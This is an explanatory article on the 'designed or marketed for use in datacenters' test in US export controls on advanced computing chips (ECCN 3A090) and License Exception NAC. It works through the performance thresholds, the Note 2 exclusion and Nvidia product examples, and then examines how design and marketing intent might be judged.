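# The datacenter marketing test in US chip export controls (ECCN 3A090) and License Exception NAC

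## The export rules and performance measures behind the test

The datacenter test in US export law is whether an advanced computing chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." It is part of Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, the entry on the US control list that covers advanced computing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods, added the test in October 2023. Since then, two chips with equal computing performance can face different rules because one is a server product and the other a desktop product. Depending on the chip's performance, the test can determine whether a company needs a license to sell it to China, whether the company may ship it after notifying BIS under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), or whether the chip falls outside 3A090.

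### How the Export Administration Regulations work

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technology that leave the United States, and to some items made abroad. Most exports need no license. Whether a particular export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose.

An exporter first classifies its product under the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of numbered entries, each with a technical description. In "3A090" the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods, and 090 for the entry. Related software and technology have their own entries, with a D or an E in place of the A. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the upper tier of chips, .b the lower tier, and .c high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside many AI processors. Another entry, 4A090, covers computers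 and circuit assemblies that contain 3A090 chips, so a server maker has to know the status of the chips inside its machines. One commenter asked for an exemption for computers containing a single such chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refused in the preamble to its October 2023 rule, because exporters could then avoid the chip control by building the chip into a larger product.

The exporter does this classification itself. It may ask BIS for a formal determination but usually doesn't have to, and BIS doesn't require one for the use of NAC. In practice the chip's maker knows the specifications and works out the ECCN, and resellers tend to rely on the result. When the classification depends on a speed or a die size, anyone with the data sheet can repeat the calculation. Self-classification matters more for the datacenter test, because the company making the first judgement is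 often the one whose design and marketing are in question.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. Every entry lists one or more reasons for control, and each reason carries a license requirement for certain countries. The main reason for 3A090 is "regional stability". The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is a separate destination, and the chip rules usually name it beside D:5. The chip controls have applied there since January 17, 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 lists countries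 that raise missile technology concerns, and A:5 and A:6 list allies and partners that get easier terms.

An item that requires a license can still be exported if BIS approves the application. BIS reviews each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case judgement. A license exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without applying, as long as the shipment meets stated conditions. NAC is one such exception. Its companion, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), does not require exporters to notify BIS.

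The EAR also contain end-use controls, which can require a license because of what an item will be used for, even when its classification and destination do not. In October 2022 BIS created one for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing capacity, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) An exporter who knows that an item within the control's scope is going into such a machine needs a license and cannot use a license exception instead.

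US export controls can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself a product of that technology or software, and if it meets further conditions. BIS wrote a version for advanced computing in 2022. Without it, a foreign factory could have made a chip with American tools and shipped it directly to a Chinese buyer.

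### The October 2022 definition

Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games. Drawing images involves doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how this parallel design made GPUs the standard hardware for AI, whose core operations reduce to multiplying matrices and vectors. Because of this shared origin, chips for games and chips for training AI models do much the same thing, which makes them difficult to regulate.

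The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it was controlling the chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7 of that year. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, improve weapons calculations (including for nuclear weapons), and monitor its own citizens. The rule created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send items in these categories to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It allowed only three license exceptions, broadly for repairs and replacement parts, for US government agencies, and for certain software such as updates. BIS expected about 1,600 extra license applications a year.

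BIS justified controlling the chips themselves, and not only their military use, by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defense sector. BIS argued that under this policy, neither exporters nor the US government can easily tell which transactions will stay civilian. A control based on the chip's properties doesn't require them to make that judgment.

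The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it reached the thresholds for two such properties. The first was processing performance, the number of trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the operation, with a threshold of 4800. The second was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives that threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, totaled across all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding connections to volatile memory.

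This definition did not mention datacenters, marketing or the maker's purpose, but the transfer rate indirectly helped distinguish datacenter chips from desktop graphics cards. Developers train large AI models on many chips that must constantly exchange results, so fast links are a sign that a chip was made for this work. A desktop graphics card usually works alone or nearly so. It could exceed the arithmetic threshold of 4800 and still stay outside 3A090 because its links were slow.

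### Why BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023

A two-part threshold is weak because a chip can escape it by falling below either part. A maker could slow a chip's links to just under 600 gigabytes per second or reduce its arithmetic performance, while leaving the other unchanged, and sell it to China without a license under 3A090. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using datacenters abroad that contained them.

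Exporters also complained about the 2022 rule. BIS received 43 responsive comments on 78 topics, and several concerned the performance figure. The definition of TOPS depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide but decided to change the rule's text instead.

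The new entry, in force from November 17, 2023, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the old performance figure with a stricter definition. Density is new, and BIS added it to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter chips that together match a restricted one. The thresholds no longer include the transfer rate, as the National Law Review (2023) noted. In the rule, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the parameter, but the revised paragraphs .a and .b do not contain it. BIS also widened the license requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6.

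Dropping the transfer rate closed the easiest way to avoid the controls, but it also removed the criterion that had kept many desktop chips outside 3A090, just as BIS was lowering the performance floor. BIS responded with the Note 2 exclusion, which excludes a chip from 3A090 if it fails the datacenter test and its TPP is below 4800. BIS said the aim was to keep the expanded thresholds from catching a growing number of non-datacenter chips. That was a realistic concern, because the thresholds are fixed and chips keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit arithmetic performance on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubles every 1.43 years. If desktop chips improved at the same rate, a product line at 1600 TPP would reach 4800 in a little over two years.

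### Total processing performance and performance density

The technical notes to 3A090 define the first measure as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step in multiplying matrices, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the figure on a data sheet. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the results for all processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

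Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on a common scale. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a raw count would make it look twice as powerful at 8 bits. With TPP, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4800. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise popular estimates of GPU progress for mixing precisions, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

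TPP also excludes any speedup from sparsity. Some GPUs can skip part of the work when enough of the numbers in a matrix are zero (on Nvidia's chips, at least two in every group of four). Data sheets often advertise the resulting higher speed, but the exporter has to use the figure for dense matrices, where the chip skips none of the work.

The second measure is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

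A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a modern chip package may hold several. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories produce.

A hypothetical chip performs 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, without sparsity. Its TPP at that bit length is 2 × 100 × 16 = 3200. On 8-bit numbers it performs 180 trillion, which gives 2 × 180 × 8 = 2880. The chip's TPP is the higher figure, 3200. The exporter ignores sparsity, even if the data sheet advertises twice the 16-bit speed with it, which would imply 6400. The package holds one advanced logic die of 500 square millimetres and an older planar die of 100 square millimetres that handles connections. Only the logic die's area counts, so the performance density is 3200 ÷ 500 = 6.4. Including the planar die would lower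 it to about 5.3.

3A090.a covers a chip if its TPP is 4800 or more, or if its TPP is 1600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more. The invented chip meets the second condition. Its TPP of 3200 is below 4800, so the 2022 definition would not have covered it, however fast its links were. If the maker split the design into two chips, each would have a TPP of 1600 on 250 square millimetres of silicon. The density would still be 6.4, so 3A090.a would still cover both. Splitting the design again would bring each chip below the 1600 floor, but a buyer would then need four chips, and the links between them, to do the work of the original. The original chip's TPP is also low enough for the Note 2 exclusion, so whether 3A090 covers it depends on the datacenter test.

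Both measures are based on a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance. Neither accounts for the size or speed of its memory or, since 2023, the speed of its links to other chips, so chips with identical figures can differ a good deal in capability.

### The rules in order of date

- October 2022: BIS created ECCN 3A090, with thresholds for processing performance and transfer rate.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the entry around TPP and performance density, and added the datacenter test and NAC.
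- April 2024: BIS corrected errors in the 2023 rules and clarified them, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) records.
- January 15, 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added one on AI model weights; the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) lists worldwide license requirements and changes to NAC and ACA among its contents.
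- January 16, 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced the foundry presumption, under which chip fabricators and packagers must treat certain advanced chips as 3A090.a datacenter chips unless the contrary is shown.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
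- May 2026: BIS issued guidance on the chip controls, without amending the regulations.
- November 19, 2026: BIS put in force an interim final rule that controls remote access to advanced chips, narrows the ways to overcome the foundry presumption and, as Morrison Foerster reports, rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

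## How the test sorts chips into controlled, notifiable and free

To classify a chip under 3A090, an exporter calculates its TPP and performance density, which put it in the upper tier, the lower tier or neither. The exporter also applies the datacenter test, which requires judgment. The result determines whether some chips need a license or fall outside the entry. For other chips, it only determines whether the exporter needs a license or can use NAC.

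### The two performance tiers

The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4800, and also a chip with a TPP of at least 1600 if its performance density reaches 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a chip whose density is below 5.92 and which meets either of these conditions:

- its TPP is at least 2400 but below 4800, and its density is at least 1.6
- its TPP is at least 1600, and its density is at least 3.2

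*BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, by Duffy, Slack and Coval of the law firm Fenwick, describes the upper tier as chips that could be particularly useful for datacenter processing. It describes the lower tier as less advanced chips that are still useful for training in datacenters.

A datacenter chip with a TPP below 1600 is in neither tier, and one with a TPP of 4800 or more is in the upper tier, whatever its density. Between those limits, a chip can avoid both tiers by spreading its performance over enough silicon, and the area required jumps at a TPP of 2400. To stay out of both tiers, a chip with a TPP of 2300 needs a density below 3.2, which takes more than 719 square millimetres of advanced logic, while one with a TPP of 2500 needs a density below 1.6, which takes more than 1,562 square millimetres.

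The second condition for the lower tier has no ceiling on TPP, so read on its own, it would also cover a chip with a TPP of 6000 and a density of 4, which is already in the upper tier. The overlap could matter because exporters can use NAC for lower-tier datacenter chips but not for upper-tier ones. According to Duffy and colleagues, the upper tier takes priority, so exporters can't use NAC for a datacenter chip that meets the criteria of 3A090.a.

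Both tiers cover much more than GPUs. A note to the entry lists neural processors, vision processors, programmable logic devices and chips designed for a single application, among others. Without using the datacenter test, paragraph .c separately covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. Paragraph .c doesn't apply to memory that shares a package with a processor if the package mainly does processing.

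The thresholds above come from the full text of the entry that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025, when it corrected an error in the license table. They appear to be unchanged since then. The summary of BIS's interim final rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, mentions no change to the thresholds or to Note 2, and Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes none.

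The November rule changed where exporters need a license. The 2025 text required one for upper-tier chips worldwide. BIS has withdrawn that requirement and returned to requiring a license for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert chips. Both versions cover China.

### The Note 2 exclusion

Note 2 removes a chip from both tiers if the chip is not designed or marketed for datacenters and has a TPP below 4800. For a chip that is not designed or marketed for datacenters but has a TPP of 4800 or more, the note refers exporters to License Exceptions NAC and ACA.

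Every lower-tier chip has a TPP below 4800, because a TPP of 4800 or more would put it in the upper tier. Note 2 therefore removes every lower-tier chip that fails the datacenter test, so in practice 3A090.b covers only datacenter chips. The upper tier is more complicated because it includes chips with TPPs above and below 4800.

| Chip's position by TPP and density | Passes the datacenter test? | Result for export to China |
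|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, any TPP | Yes | License |
| Upper tier, TPP of 4800 or more | No | NAC |
| Upper tier, TPP below 4800 | No | Outside 3A090 |
| Lower tier | Yes | NAC |
| Lower tier | No | Outside 3A090 |

The datacenter test makes the most difference to upper-tier chips with a TPP between 1600 and 4800. A datacenter chip in this range needs a license for China, while a desktop chip with identical figures falls outside 3A090, so its exporter doesn't have to notify BIS. The difference is smaller at 4800 and above, where the datacenter chip still needs a license and the desktop chip is covered but can use NAC.

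Chips marked "License" in the table may still be approved for export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews applications for certain chips case by case. For chips marked "NAC", BIS reviews each notification and can respond by requiring a license application, so a sale may not go ahead. Duffy and colleagues report that BIS decided against publishing a list of eligible chips because its review also considers the buyer, the use and the quantity.

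BIS wrote Note 2 to stop fixed thresholds from capturing more and more non-datacenter chips, but the 4800 threshold is also fixed, and Nvidia's fastest desktop card already exceeded it when the rule took effect.

### The decision procedure

One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it was changing the text of 3A090 to simplify the calculations. Under the current entry, an exporter who wants to send a processor to China can work through six steps:

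1. Calculate the chip's TPP and performance density. Use speeds for dense matrices, and if the chip supports several bit lengths, keep the highest TPP.
2. If the TPP is below 1600, stop. The chip is outside both tiers.
3. If the TPP is at least 4800, or the density is at least 5.92, put the chip in the upper tier. Otherwise, put it in the lower tier if its density is at least 3.2, or if its TPP is at least 2400 and its density at least 1.6. If it fits neither tier, stop.
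4. Decide whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." If it isn't and its TPP is below 4800, stop, because Note 2 excludes it.
5. If the chip is in the upper tier and passes the datacenter test, apply for a license. For any other chip that has reached this step, consider NAC.
6. Check the buyer and the end use against the EAR's other restrictions, even if the procedure ended at an earlier step.

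The last step is necessary because a chip outside 3A090 is still subject to the EAR. It may fall under another entry, such as 3A991.p, which covers less powerful chips and carries lighter restrictions. A prohibited buyer or use can also trigger a license requirement, even for a chip that the performance thresholds don't cover. With narrow exceptions, such a buyer or use also rules out NAC.

An exporter can't avoid the procedure by shipping to a Chinese company's office in another country. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. For certain chips, fabricators and packagers can't start at the first step, because the foundry presumption treats those chips as upper-tier datacenter chips from the outset.

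A board or computer that contains a 3A090 chip falls under 4A090, or under a special ".z" paragraph of another entry that already covers the product. The chip's license requirement then applies to the product in addition to any others. If Note 2 excludes the chip, the chip doesn't bring the board or computer under those provisions.

### Five Nvidia products

Five products from Nvidia's Ada Lovelace generation show how the procedure works. Nvidia sells the L4, L40 and L40S as datacenter products, and the GeForce RTX 4080 and RTX 4090 as desktop graphics cards. Each name refers to a whole card, but the calculation uses the chip on it. None of the five fell under the 2022 definition, because they communicate with other chips through a standard expansion slot, at far below the 600 gigabytes per second it required.

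The table relies on Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes, and on Nvidia's division between datacenter and desktop products. The speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic on dense matrices, so multiplying them by 8 gives the TPP.

| Product | Sold for | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Datacenters | 242.5 | 1940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | License |
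| L40 | Datacenters | 362 | 2896 | 608.5 | 4.8 | NAC |
| L40S | Datacenters | 733 | 5864 | 608.5 | 9.6 | License |
| RTX 4080 | Desktops | 389.9 | 3119 | 378.6 | 8.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | Desktops | 660.6 | 5285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | NAC |

The L4's TPP is 242.5 × 8 = 1940, and its performance density is 1940 ÷ 294.5 = 6.6. The TPP is well below 4800, but it is above 1600 and the density is above 5.92, so the chip is in the upper tier. Nvidia sells the L4 for datacenters, so Note 2 doesn't exempt it, and an exporter needs a license to send it to China. Small errors in the published figures wouldn't change this. The die would have to be about 328 square millimetres, 11 percent larger than it is, for the density to fall to 5.92.

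The RTX 4080 has a TPP of 389.9 × 8 = 3119 and a performance density of 3119 ÷ 378.6 = 8.2, which put it in the upper tier for the same reason as the L4. But Nvidia sells it for desktops and its TPP is below 4800, so Note 2 excludes it from 3A090.

The RTX 4080 therefore falls outside the entry, although it is about 60 percent faster than the L4 and has a higher performance density. Only the datacenter test accounts for their different treatment. An exporter would need a license for the same RTX 4080 if Nvidia had designed and marketed it for datacenters, and the L4 would be outside the entry as a desktop card.

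Another surprising result in the table comes from density rather than the datacenter test. The L40 can use NAC while the L4 needs a license, even though both are datacenter products and the L40 is about 50% faster. The L40 has more than twice as much silicon, which brings its density down to 4.8 and puts it in the lower tier. The stricter treatment of the L4 makes sense if the worry is that buyers will combine small chips, since three L4s have a total TPP of 5820, almost the same as one L40S.

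The L40S and L40 use the same die design, AD102, but Nvidia's data sheets give the L40S about twice the 8-bit speed, which is enough to put it in the upper tier instead of the lower one. The technical notes require exporters to use the highest speed that is theoretically possible, and to assume that this is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its product literature. The vendor's own statements therefore affect even the numerical part of the classification. An exporter who follows the data sheet gets a TPP of 2896 for the L40. If the L40's silicon could run at the speed of the L40S with different settings, BIS could argue that the theoretical maximum is higher, so the data sheet may not settle a dispute over the number.

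Nvidia's RTX 4090 uses the same AD102 die design as the L40 and L40S. Its TPP of 5285 puts it in the upper tier and is too high for Note 2, but it can use NAC because it is a desktop product. Of the three products, only the L40S needs a license for export to China. Exporters can notify BIS instead for the RTX 4090 and for the L40, which qualifies because its performance is lower.

Nvidia's data sheets also list speeds with sparsity, which are twice as high, and using them by mistake would change two of these results. The L40 would have a TPP of 5792 and would need a license. The RTX 4080 would have a TPP of 6238, so it would lose the Note 2 exclusion and its exporter would have to notify BIS before shipping it to China.

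### What the 4800 limit prevents

Without the limit in Note 2, a chip of any speed could leave 3A090 by failing the datacenter test. The RTX 4090 shows why BIS would want to prevent this, since it has 90 percent of the L40S's TPP and, without the limit, a Chinese buyer could import it with no notice to BIS under this entry. With the limit, a company that moves a very fast chip from its datacenter range to its desktop range can at most replace a license application with a notification.

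The limit doesn't stop a buyer from combining several chips below it, because TPP is measured per chip. Two RTX 4080s have a combined TPP of 6238, more than one L40S, but putting them in one computer doesn't change their status. Under BIS's guidance, as Duffy and colleagues quote it, the test is whether "any" of the chips in a computer or board meets the relevant limits, so each chip is checked separately.

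BIS introduced performance density to deal with this kind of substitution, but only among datacenter chips. Note 2 limits TPP but not density, so a very dense desktop chip can still escape the controls. This is reasonable if desktop chips are poor substitutes for datacenter chips, since buyers would gain little by collecting them. If they are good substitutes, buyers can get around the controls by collecting desktop chips, as they could with datacenter chips before the density threshold.

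The exclusion also affects controls outside 3A090 that depend on a chip's classification. The November 2026 rule requires a license for certain exports to datacenters that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, that control covers chips in 3A090.a and .b and the computers and related products that contain them. About 2,050 L40S cards would exceed the threshold. A datacenter with 10,000 RTX 4080s would have more than 31 million TPP, but those cards would be outside the control as long as Note 2 excluded them. The older end-use control on supercomputers could still apply to a very large installation in China.

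A fixed limit also means that nearly identical chips can face different rules. A desktop chip with a TPP of 4799 is outside 3A090, while one at 4800 is in the upper tier and needs at least a notification before it goes to China. The RTX 4090 is only about 10 percent above the limit, so a modest reduction in its speed would put it below.

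## What the words mean and how intent is shown

Unlike the performance limits, the datacenter test depends on what a company set out to build and what it told its customers. BIS introduced the test without defining "designed", "marketed" or "datacenter".

### Reading the phrase

Note 2 excludes chips below the limit that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters." Read alone, this could mean that a chip must be neither designed nor marketed for datacenters, or that it needs to meet only one of those conditions. The rest of the rule supports the first, stricter reading. Note 2 refers faster non-datacenter chips to NAC, and the Bureau of Industry and Security closed NAC to upper-tier items "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter." On the looser reading, Note 2 would refer a chip designed but not marketed for datacenters to NAC, which excludes it.

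So either design or marketing is enough to make a chip a datacenter chip. Meta, for example, designs AI accelerators for its own servers, and a chip like that qualifies even if the company never advertises or sells it. The controls don't depend on a sale either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) quotes the definition of an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so a company can need a license to send its own chips to its own building abroad.

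The phrase "marketed for use in datacenters" has no qualifier such as "primarily" or "exclusively". A chip that its maker advertises for both desktops and server racks therefore meets the description, even if most buyers put it in desktops. Classification also doesn't depend on what buyers do with a chip. A company that fills a warehouse with gaming cards doesn't change the cards' classification, although an end-use control may apply.

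The EAR put defined terms in quotation marks, and the three words appear without them. When a commenter asked for an exact definition of "production", the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the EAR already had one and that there should be no ambiguity. It couldn't have said the same about "designed", because the EAR define "designed or modified" only for missile technology, roughly as having properties from development that make an item fit for a particular application.

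The FAQs don't define the words either. One answer about NAC lists what an exporter must file, including documents on whether the item is "designed or marketed for datacenter or consumer use." This wording lists only two uses, which leaves out chips for professional workstations, cars and factory cameras. The regulation's test is only whether a chip is designed or marketed for datacenters, so a chip doesn't have to be a consumer product to qualify for the Note 2 exclusion.

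What counts as a datacenter is also unclear. A cloud company's campus obviously does, but a hospital's server room, a rack in a university basement or a cabinet of computers beside a phone mast might not, and vendors advertise chips for all of these.

### What a chip's design can show

Server hardware often looks different from desktop hardware. A server card may have only a heat sink, because the server's own fans blow air through the whole case, while a desktop card usually has its own fans. Server cards are also often slimmer, so that more fit in a rack. Many have error-correcting memory, which repairs stray changes to stored data that could spoil a long calculation. Cards for training large models may have fast links to other chips.

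Nvidia's L40S datacenter card and RTX 4090 desktop card use the same AD102 die, so comparing them shows how far these features help. The table uses Nvidia's specifications, and the RTX 4090 listed is Nvidia's own-brand version.

| Feature | L40S | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Heat sink, using the server's fans | Its own fans |
| Width | 2 slots | 3 slots |
| Memory | 48 GB | 24 GB |
| Error correction | Yes | Yes, if the user turns it on |
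| Dedicated links to other GPUs | No | No |
| Display outputs | 4 | 4 |

The two cards differ in cooling, width and amount of memory, but these are choices about the card, and 3A090 classifies the chip. The products barely differ in the features that depend more on the chip, such as error correction, links and display outputs.

Design is much better evidence of intent for Nvidia's largest AI processors than for chips that serve several markets. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, has fast links to other GPUs and has no monitor outputs, so nobody could plausibly present it as a gaming chip. Whether a chip that serves several markets counts as a datacenter chip depends mostly on its marketing.

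Elsewhere in the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a criterion for chip fabricators should be something the fabricator already knows or can easily find out, and should be "highly indicative" of a controlled chip. By that standard, cooling is a poor criterion for the datacenter test. It is easy to check, but a workshop can replace a card's fans with a heat sink without altering the chip. High-bandwidth memory is more indicative, but a test based on it would miss the L4, L40 and L40S datacenter cards, which use ordinary graphics memory.

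### BIS asks for a definition

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in October 2023, it asked the public how to "more specifically define" chips not designed or marketed for datacenters, and how to narrow the entry to chips that would raise concerns about training large AI systems. BIS put the test into force that November without waiting for the answers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, replied in January 2024 without defining a non-datacenter chip. It suggested that BIS discuss more precise technical limits with its advisory committees and exempt chips sold on the mass market. It took the criteria for this exemption from an existing note on software, which covers products that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install without much help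 from the supplier.

With Note 2, BIS wanted to leave out chips that were of less concern for training large AI systems, whereas the association's exemption would leave out chips that governments can't control effectively "because of the way they are sold", however useful they might be. The association also proposed no performance limit, so the RTX 4090, which shops sell and buyers install themselves, could have fallen outside 3A090 altogether.

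In the same comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed defining a datacenter as "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" through complex networks, computing and storage. It wanted to separate the shared facilities where companies train AI models from the smaller systems, spread across many locations, where they run them. The wording doesn't separate them very well, because an office server room also gives people shared access to applications and data, and a company training a model in its own building might argue that it doesn't share access with anyone.

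The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) seems to have noticed part of the problem. When it wrote to BIS again in April 2024, it added that a datacenter should also have a minimum amount of computing power, which BIS would choose. It based this proposal on the EAR's definition of a supercomputer. A minimum would exclude office server rooms, but it would also create a difficulty for chip makers, who often don't know how large an installation the buyer will build.

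BIS had issued a rule of corrections and clarifications earlier that month, but the association listed both the definition and the mass-market exemption among the points that BIS had "not yet addressed". In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said its new rule for foundries aimed to answer a common request for more detailed guidance. But the presumption in that rule only changes who has to prove that a chip isn't for datacenters, and it relies on the same phrase.

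Morrison Foerster's summary indicates that the revised presumption of November 2026 still depends on whether chips are "designed or marketed for data centers." The firm also reports that the new rule treats separate facilities as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This helps an operator add up its computing power under the new remote-access control, but it doesn't help a chip maker decide what it designed a chip for. The firm's list of the main changes includes no definition of "designed" or "marketed".

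A maker could also prove its purpose by building a physical limit into the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked about such limits in 2023, in a separate question about exempting chips that can't work together in large numbers. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI accelerators that could exchange data quickly with each other but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using keys stored in tamperproof hardware. Buyers could train small and medium models but would struggle to connect many groups to train a large one.

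The Semiconductor Industry Association responded that such mechanisms would put off foreign buyers, who might fear that the US government could use them for surveillance. It also doubted that anyone could track chips this way when the industry ships more than a trillion semiconductors a year. BIS's example mechanism limited communication and didn't require tracking, so the tracking objection doesn't apply to it. The worry about buyers is more serious, because a customer can't easily check what a locked part of a chip does.

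### Whose intent counts

The phrase doesn't identify whose design or marketing matters. For most products this makes no difference, because the company that designs the chip also decides how to sell it.

If a company's brochure for a professional workstation card says the card also works well in rack servers, the company has marketed it for datacenters, because the test isn't limited to cards marketed primarily for that use. If the card's TPP is above 4800, the company can't use NAC for it. A simple way to avoid this is to sell separate models, each with its own data sheet and its own evidence of purpose. In 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in workstation editions and a Server Edition, which has a heat sink and no fans. Having separate models doesn't settle what happens if a server manufacturer puts the workstation edition in a rack machine and advertises that. The chip maker's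 intent would matter more if it had certified the card for that server or helped to pay for the advertisement.

When separate models contain the same die, another question is whether "designed" refers to the die or the product. Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 and the L40, which both use the AD102 die, on the same day in September 2022, so it must have known while developing the die that it would go into datacenters as well as gaming computers. If "designed" referred to the die, the RTX 4090 would be a datacenter chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures suggest that it looks at the product instead, since it asks for the model name or number in a NAC notification and recommends filing for one model at a time. Judging by model is practical, but it means the rules can treat the same die differently depending on how the vendor brands it.

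Nvidia has some unusually good evidence that it didn't intend its GeForce gaming cards for datacenters. In December 2017 it changed the license for the GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the card, to prohibit "datacenter deployment". It told reporters that the cards were never designed for the heat or the hardware and software demands of running around the clock in a datacenter, and that it didn't mean to stop researchers who worked on a smaller scale. Nvidia didn't define "datacenter", and BIS later didn't either.

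This evidence is stronger because Nvidia can't have changed the license to pass the datacenter test, which BIS introduced almost six years later. Nvidia did have a commercial reason, since its datacenter cards cost far more and it didn't want customers to buy gaming cards instead, but the change is still evidence of how it meant to sell each product.

The terms also support the opposite argument. A company has little reason to forbid a use that nobody wants, so the ban suggests that Nvidia knew GeForce cards worked well enough in datacenters to compete with its own server products. Nvidia also made an exception for blockchain processing in datacenters. Permitting a use isn't the same as advertising it, but the exception weakens any claim that Nvidia kept GeForce out of datacenters entirely. A license binds the user of the software, but a buyer in China may ignore it.

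A reseller may market a chip for a use its maker did not intend. For example, a distributor could advertise the RTX 4080, which is outside 3A090 as a desktop card, as a cheap alternative to the L4 for server racks. The card would then be marketed for datacenters, though not by Nvidia. If only the maker's marketing counts, chip makers can leave datacenter marketing to their distributors. But if anyone's marketing counts, one distributor could change the card's status for every other exporter, most of whom would never see the advertisement.

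It would make more sense to hold the distributor to its own advertisement when it exports the card, and to hold Nvidia to that advertisement only if Nvidia encouraged it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already separates exporters in a similar way under NAC, treating an approval as valid only for the company that applied. But that rule concerns permission to ship, whereas an ECCN normally applies to an item regardless of who sells it. The obvious evidence of how the distributor marketed the card would be its web pages, price lists and messages to customers. BIS has also published warning signs for the diversion of advanced chips, which an exporter can use to help judge a suspicious buyer but not to determine whose marketing counts.

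A maker can also change how it markets a chip after launch, but not the chip's original design. Suppose it launches a desktop card with a TPP of 3000 and a density of 7, then starts advertising it for servers six months later. It could ship the card to China without a license under 3A090 for the first six months, but needs one from then on. Cards exported before the change left lawfully, but if a buyer in another country later sends one to China, that is a new transaction, and the new marketing may count.

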